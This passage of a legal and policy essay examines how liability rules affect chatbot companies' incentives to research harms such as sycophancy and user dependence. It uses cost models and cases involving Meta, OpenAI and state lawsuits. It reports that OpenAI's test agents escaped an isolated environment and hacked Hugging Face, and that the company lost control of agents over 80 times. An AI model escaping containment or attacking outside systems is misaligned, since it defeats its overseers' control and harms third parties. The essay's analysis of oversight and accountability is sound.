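| Studies it and fixes any harm | $5 million | $5 million |
| Fixes it without a study | $15 million | $15 million |
| Studies it and leaves any harm alone | $22 million if plaintiffs obtain the study, plus any punitive damages | The same |

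A company that has found the harm might still leave it unfixed and gamble that nobody will see the study. Suppose the fix costs $15 million, a lost lawsuit costs $100 million, and plaintiffs have no other evidence. The gamble saves money on average if the chance of the study coming out is below 15%. If a jury would add $200 million in punitive damages, that threshold falls to 5%.

Punitive damages therefore push a company that has done a study toward fixing the problem. They put much less pressure on a company that never looked, because a plaintiff would find it hard to prove that the company consciously disregarded a danger. They may even discourage companies from studying the features that would be most expensive to fix or remove. If removing the affectionate feature would cost $500 million in lost subscriptions, a company that cares only about money will keep it whatever a study finds,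 so the study would only produce evidence against the company.

Real studies can also be wrong. If this one wrongly flagged 10% of harmless features, and the company fixed those too, the average cost would rise to $6.2 million and *q* would have to exceed 0.31. A poor company may not run a study at all. A company with only $20 million can lose no more than that in court, so skipping the study costs it at most $4 million on average, even if plaintiffs are certain to win.

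### Shavell's theory and Wagner's objection

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) works out a more general version of this calculation, comparing strict liability with several kinds of negligence rule. According to the summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), strict liability leads companies to do the right amount of research and take the right amount of care. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm even if it didn't know about the risk, so it gains from studying the risk whenever the study costs less than it is likely to save. Under negligence, the result depends on details such as whether courts consider only the precautions a company took or also whether it should have learned more about the risk.

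Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can weaken a company's incentive to investigate whether its product is dangerous. A company that doesn't know can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. If it investigates and finds a serious danger, it may have to pay more for the same cover. In California, a company also can't insure against its own willful wrongs, so if it finds a danger and does nothing about it, its insurance may not cover the resulting harm.

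Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied the related question of whether the law should make companies publish what they learn about their products. When publication is voluntary, a company with a bad result can stay silent, and customers can't tell it apart from a company that never did a study. When publication is compulsory, the public sees every result, but fewer companies do studies because they can no longer hide bad results, which makes a study worth less to them. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society.

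The conflict disappears in the model under strict liability, because customers know they will be fully compensated and don't need to care about the risk. Full compensation is a more realistic assumption for a broken appliance than for a child's death. The conflict also disappears if the government can perfectly regulate how much testing companies do, because then a duty to publish can't reduce testing.

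The law professor Wendy Wagner is much more pessimistic. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), she reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce, and partly blamed the rules of causation. A person who develops cancer must produce scientific evidence that the chemical can cause that kind of illness. If the manufacturer hasn't done the research, usually nobody has, and the case fails before anyone asks what the manufacturer should have known, a result Wagner called "immunity for ignorance".

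Wagner criticizes Shavell's result for assuming that plaintiffs can get their evidence somewhere else. In the worked example, *q* would not be fixed, because the company could lower it by doing no research. Wagner (2004) added that companies with a lot at stake will also pay to discredit public research that suggests they are causing harm.

The defense for companies that do test properly is also unreliable, according to Wagner. Some states excuse a manufacturer whose research was state of the art, but others don't, and plaintiffs usually choose where to sue. A jury may also decide that a good testing program fell slightly short.

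Wagner's objection is strong for slow, rare harms, but chatbots are easier for outsiders to study than chemicals. Wagner cited an estimate that each study of a chemical in the federal testing program took six to eight years, whereas Kirk and colleagues ran their trial of warm and cold chatbots in four weeks. Anyone can also open an account and send a companion app 200 goodbye messages. By 2026 a plaintiff would therefore have a good chance of proving that sycophancy was a knowable risk. But if a chatbot triggers psychosis in one user in 100,000, only the company has enough conversations to notice, and it may well save money by not looking.

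Wagner distinguishes questions that science can't answer from those that nobody has funded research on. A company shouldn't have to pay damages just because nobody can ethically test whether chatbots cause psychosis. But it can check whether its heaviest users are becoming more distressed, and it has much less excuse for not doing so.

### Meta and its rivals after 2021

If Wagner is right, we would expect Meta to have cut back its research after Frances Haugen's leak in 2021 supplied evidence for thousands of lawsuits. There is evidence that Meta's lawyers tried to block or alter some studies, but the company also began new ones, including one that followed teenagers through a school year. The leak and the lawsuits seem to have changed how Meta recorded and released its research more than whether it did any.

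Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, which examined the possible harms of new products, in September 2022. It said most members would continue similar work elsewhere in the company. Meta was cutting costs that autumn and laid off 11,000 people in November, so the closure is weak evidence that fear of lawsuits reduced its research.

Outsiders also lost access. In August 2021, a month before the first stories based on Haugen's documents, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers. Facebook cited users' privacy and an FTC order, but an FTC official replied that the order allowed the company to make exceptions for good-faith research. In 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to track popular posts, and offered a replacement open to fewer people.

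Restrictions like these lower *q* because they make it harder for anyone outside the company to discover a danger. Companies can also have reasons other than liability for imposing them. Twitter, for example, ended free access to its data in 2023, when it was mainly trying to make money.

The evidence also comes disproportionately from companies that did research. A company that never surveyed its users would have had no survey findings for an employee like Haugen to leak. Meta's files may therefore make it look worse than a competitor that knew less because it did less research, and other companies could easily conclude, wrongly, that they should do less research too.

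### What AI companies publish

AI companies have published more than Wagner's theory would predict. OpenAI released its account of the failed GPT-4o update, its study of heavy use and its estimates of how many users were in distress. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were about emotional support, advice or companionship, and acknowledged that it hadn't studied whether people became dependent.

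Chatbot companies have reasons to publish that chemical manufacturers mostly lacked. They compete for researchers who want their work read, and they already analyze conversations to improve their products, so a safety study may cost them little extra. Publishing can also win trust. But a company still chooses what to release. OpenAI's estimates, for example, covered a typical week, so readers couldn't tell from them whether the problem had been growing while GPT-4o was the default model.

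The public knows little about how often AI companies send safety research through their lawyers. Plaintiffs learned about the practice at tobacco companies and Meta only after years of discovery, and the main cases against chatbot companies haven't reached that point.

### When disclosures become allegations

Events in 2026 partly tested how regulators treat a company that discloses its failures. On July 21, OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks later, state attorneys general (2026) wrote that OpenAI might have broken the law "based on facts already in the public record" and asked it to preserve its documents. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird, who led a coalition of 15 states, complained that the company had been vague and downplayed the breach.

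Eight states sued OpenAI in October, mostly over ChatGPT's safety, and cited the company's own admissions about the incident. According to Bernard and Hendrix, Iowa added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states also used warnings from whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs as evidence that the company should have known its products were dangerous. Announcing the Iowa suit, Bird quoted Sam Altman's remark to Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

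California sued OpenAI over the hacking in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI research that found more capable models are harder to supervise.

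OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had been transparent and that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The concern is reasonable, because suing a lab that reports 80 incidents but not one that doesn't count them would discourage other labs from counting.

But OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so it couldn't have hidden it. California also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, saying it answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. Some of the redactions may protect legal advice or security details. If the allegation is otherwise true, however, the state is suing partly because OpenAI withheld information, and that gives companies a reason to cooperate.

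Florida's earlier suit shows that withholding safety findings is also risky. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Companies can therefore expect lawsuits whether they publish their findings or bury them. The effect on research would depend mostly on whether companies that publish pay less, and no court has yet decided any of these cases.

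### Requiring companies to test and report

The most direct remedy is to make failure to test unlawful in itself. The court in *Borel* said in 1973 that a manufacturer must test its products, but a plaintiff can normally sue for breach of that duty only after being injured. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin 2010) proposed treating failure to test chemicals as a public nuisance, so that a court could order the research before anyone had proved physical harm.

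The law professor Alexandra Lahav has proposed a "knowledge remedy", in which courts would order defendants to do the missing research. Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal* objects that a single epidemiological study rarely demonstrates causation. That is correct, but a study doesn't have to prove causation to justify a warning or a cheap fix. It also objects that plaintiffs and their allies could sponsor their own studies. This is less convincing for chatbots, because plaintiffs can't sponsor a study of records that only the company has.

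A harder problem is deciding what companies must test. Polinsky and Shavell mention that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A chatbot company could likewise meet a vague testing rule with a seven-day experiment that measures average satisfaction. A useful rule would require the company to follow users for several months and report separately on minors, the heaviest users and people who have shown signs of distress. Regulators would have to update such a rule often, and small companies might need to share the cost of testing.

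Extending the risk assessments in Adam's Law to cover adults as well as children would encourage more safety research than raising damages would, because a company couldn't avoid the assessments by staying ignorant of its chatbot's risks.

Mandatory reporting works best when companies also have a duty to test. Drug companies must tell the Food and Drug Administration about serious, unexpected reactions in their trials, and about animal tests that suggest a significant risk to people. They can't avoid this by skipping trials, because they need the results to get approval. Chatbot companies don't need approval, so a rule that made them publish every worrying result could lead them to do fewer studies, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts.

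Companies also object that the public may misunderstand raw figures, as many people did with Meta's slide about "1 in 3 teen girls". That is a good reason to publish the method and uncertainty with each figure, but not to keep the figure secret.

### Protecting frank analysis

Some lawyers favor a privilege for self-critical analysis, which would keep a company's internal safety reviews out of lawsuits. A federal judge in Washington accepted a version of it in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), which concerned hospital staff meetings about a patient's death. The judge reasoned that doctors wouldn't criticize one another frankly if plaintiffs could read the minutes. Courts have been reluctant to extend the idea. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a cruise line's routine safety reviews, partly because companies have good reasons to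 do them anyway.

In the worked example, the privilege wouldn't lead to more studies. A company that studies the feature and fixes any harm has little to fear from the study, so it would still run one only if *q* exceeds 0.25. The privilege would mainly help a company that found the harm and did nothing. It could encourage research when results are ambiguous or when the company expects plaintiffs to quote an alarming memo that turned out to be wrong. But the tobacco companies' use of lawyers shows how readily a company might label ordinary science as protected analysis.

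A narrower protection makes more sense. Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can send analyses of medical errors to patient safety organizations, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain those analyses, though they can still get the patient's medical records. A similar rule for chatbots could protect employees' candid opinions about what went wrong, provided the company gave the results to a regulator. Plaintiffs could still obtain test data, user records and the company's decision about whether to act. Companies and plaintiffs would argue over where opinion ends and data begins, but judges already settle similar disputes about lawyers' notes.

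### Outside researchers and whistleblowers

Outside research raises *q* without depending on the company's goodwill. Companies' terms of use often forbid the kind of probing safety researchers do, and a researcher who breaks them may lose an account or be sued. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor, in which AI companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find.

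Companies worry that people with bad intentions would pose as researchers to use the safe harbor. Requiring researchers to register or to report privately first would reduce that risk, though a company shouldn't be able to approve only friendly researchers. Privacy is a more serious objection when researchers want users' real conversations. They could ask users to donate their chats, but volunteers may differ from other users, and people experiencing a delusion may be unable to give meaningful consent. The safe harbor would therefore be most useful for experiments on the chatbot itself, and would leave the study of rare harms mostly to the company's own researchers.

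Whistleblower laws make it riskier to ignore a study. In the worked example, a company that finds the harm will fix it once the chance of exposure is above 15%, and one protected employee may be enough to raise it that far. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people. A researcher who finds that a chatbot is making lonely users dependent would probably have to rely on more general laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and making users dependent may not be clearly illegal.

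Protecting whistleblowers may lead managers to commission fewer studies or tell staff to write less down. Leaked documents can also expose users' private conversations. Protecting reports to regulators more strongly than leaks to the press would limit both problems, but its effect would depend on regulators acting on the reports. Haugen gave her documents to both the government and journalists, and it was the newspaper stories that made the findings widely known.

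### Repairs after the harm is known

The federal rule against using a later repair to prove a defect, which applied to Character.AI's ban on chats with minors, also covers negligence claims. But plaintiffs can use a repair for other purposes, such as showing that the repair was possible if the company denies it. California protects companies less. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), a case about off-road vehicles, the state's Supreme Court held that plaintiffs claiming strict liability may tell the jury about a later design change. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a defect in place and risk more lawsuits just to keep evidence from one plaintiff.

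That reasoning is convincing when the defect is obvious and lawsuits are likely, but less so when a company thinks nobody has noticed. Neither rule reliably protects the investigation that comes before the repair. In a federal negligence case, a court might exclude evidence that OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, but could well admit the company's public explanation that it had no test for sycophancy. A company that wanted to limit its risk would therefore make the repair and say as little as possible about why.

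Extending the protection to every such explanation would go too far, because families often have no other way to learn what happened. Giving companies credit for prompt repairs would be better. Suppose that fixing the affectionate feature takes several months, during which users suffer a quarter of the $100 million of harm. A company that studies the feature, finds the harm and pays for it would then face an average cost of:

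$2 million + 20% × ($15 million + $25 million) = $10 million

The study now pays only if *q* is above 0.5. If a jury could also award $25 million in punitive damages for the harm during those months, the average cost would be $15 million and *q* would have to exceed 0.75. A rule that spared companies punitive damages for harm that occurred while they were promptly fixing the problem would make research more attractive, and injured users would still receive full compensation.

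The credit should require a clear warning to users in the meantime and depend on whether the repair worked. OpenAI, for example, could fairly ask for credit for quickly withdrawing the April update to GPT-4o, but it would have to keep testing the restored version to retain that credit.
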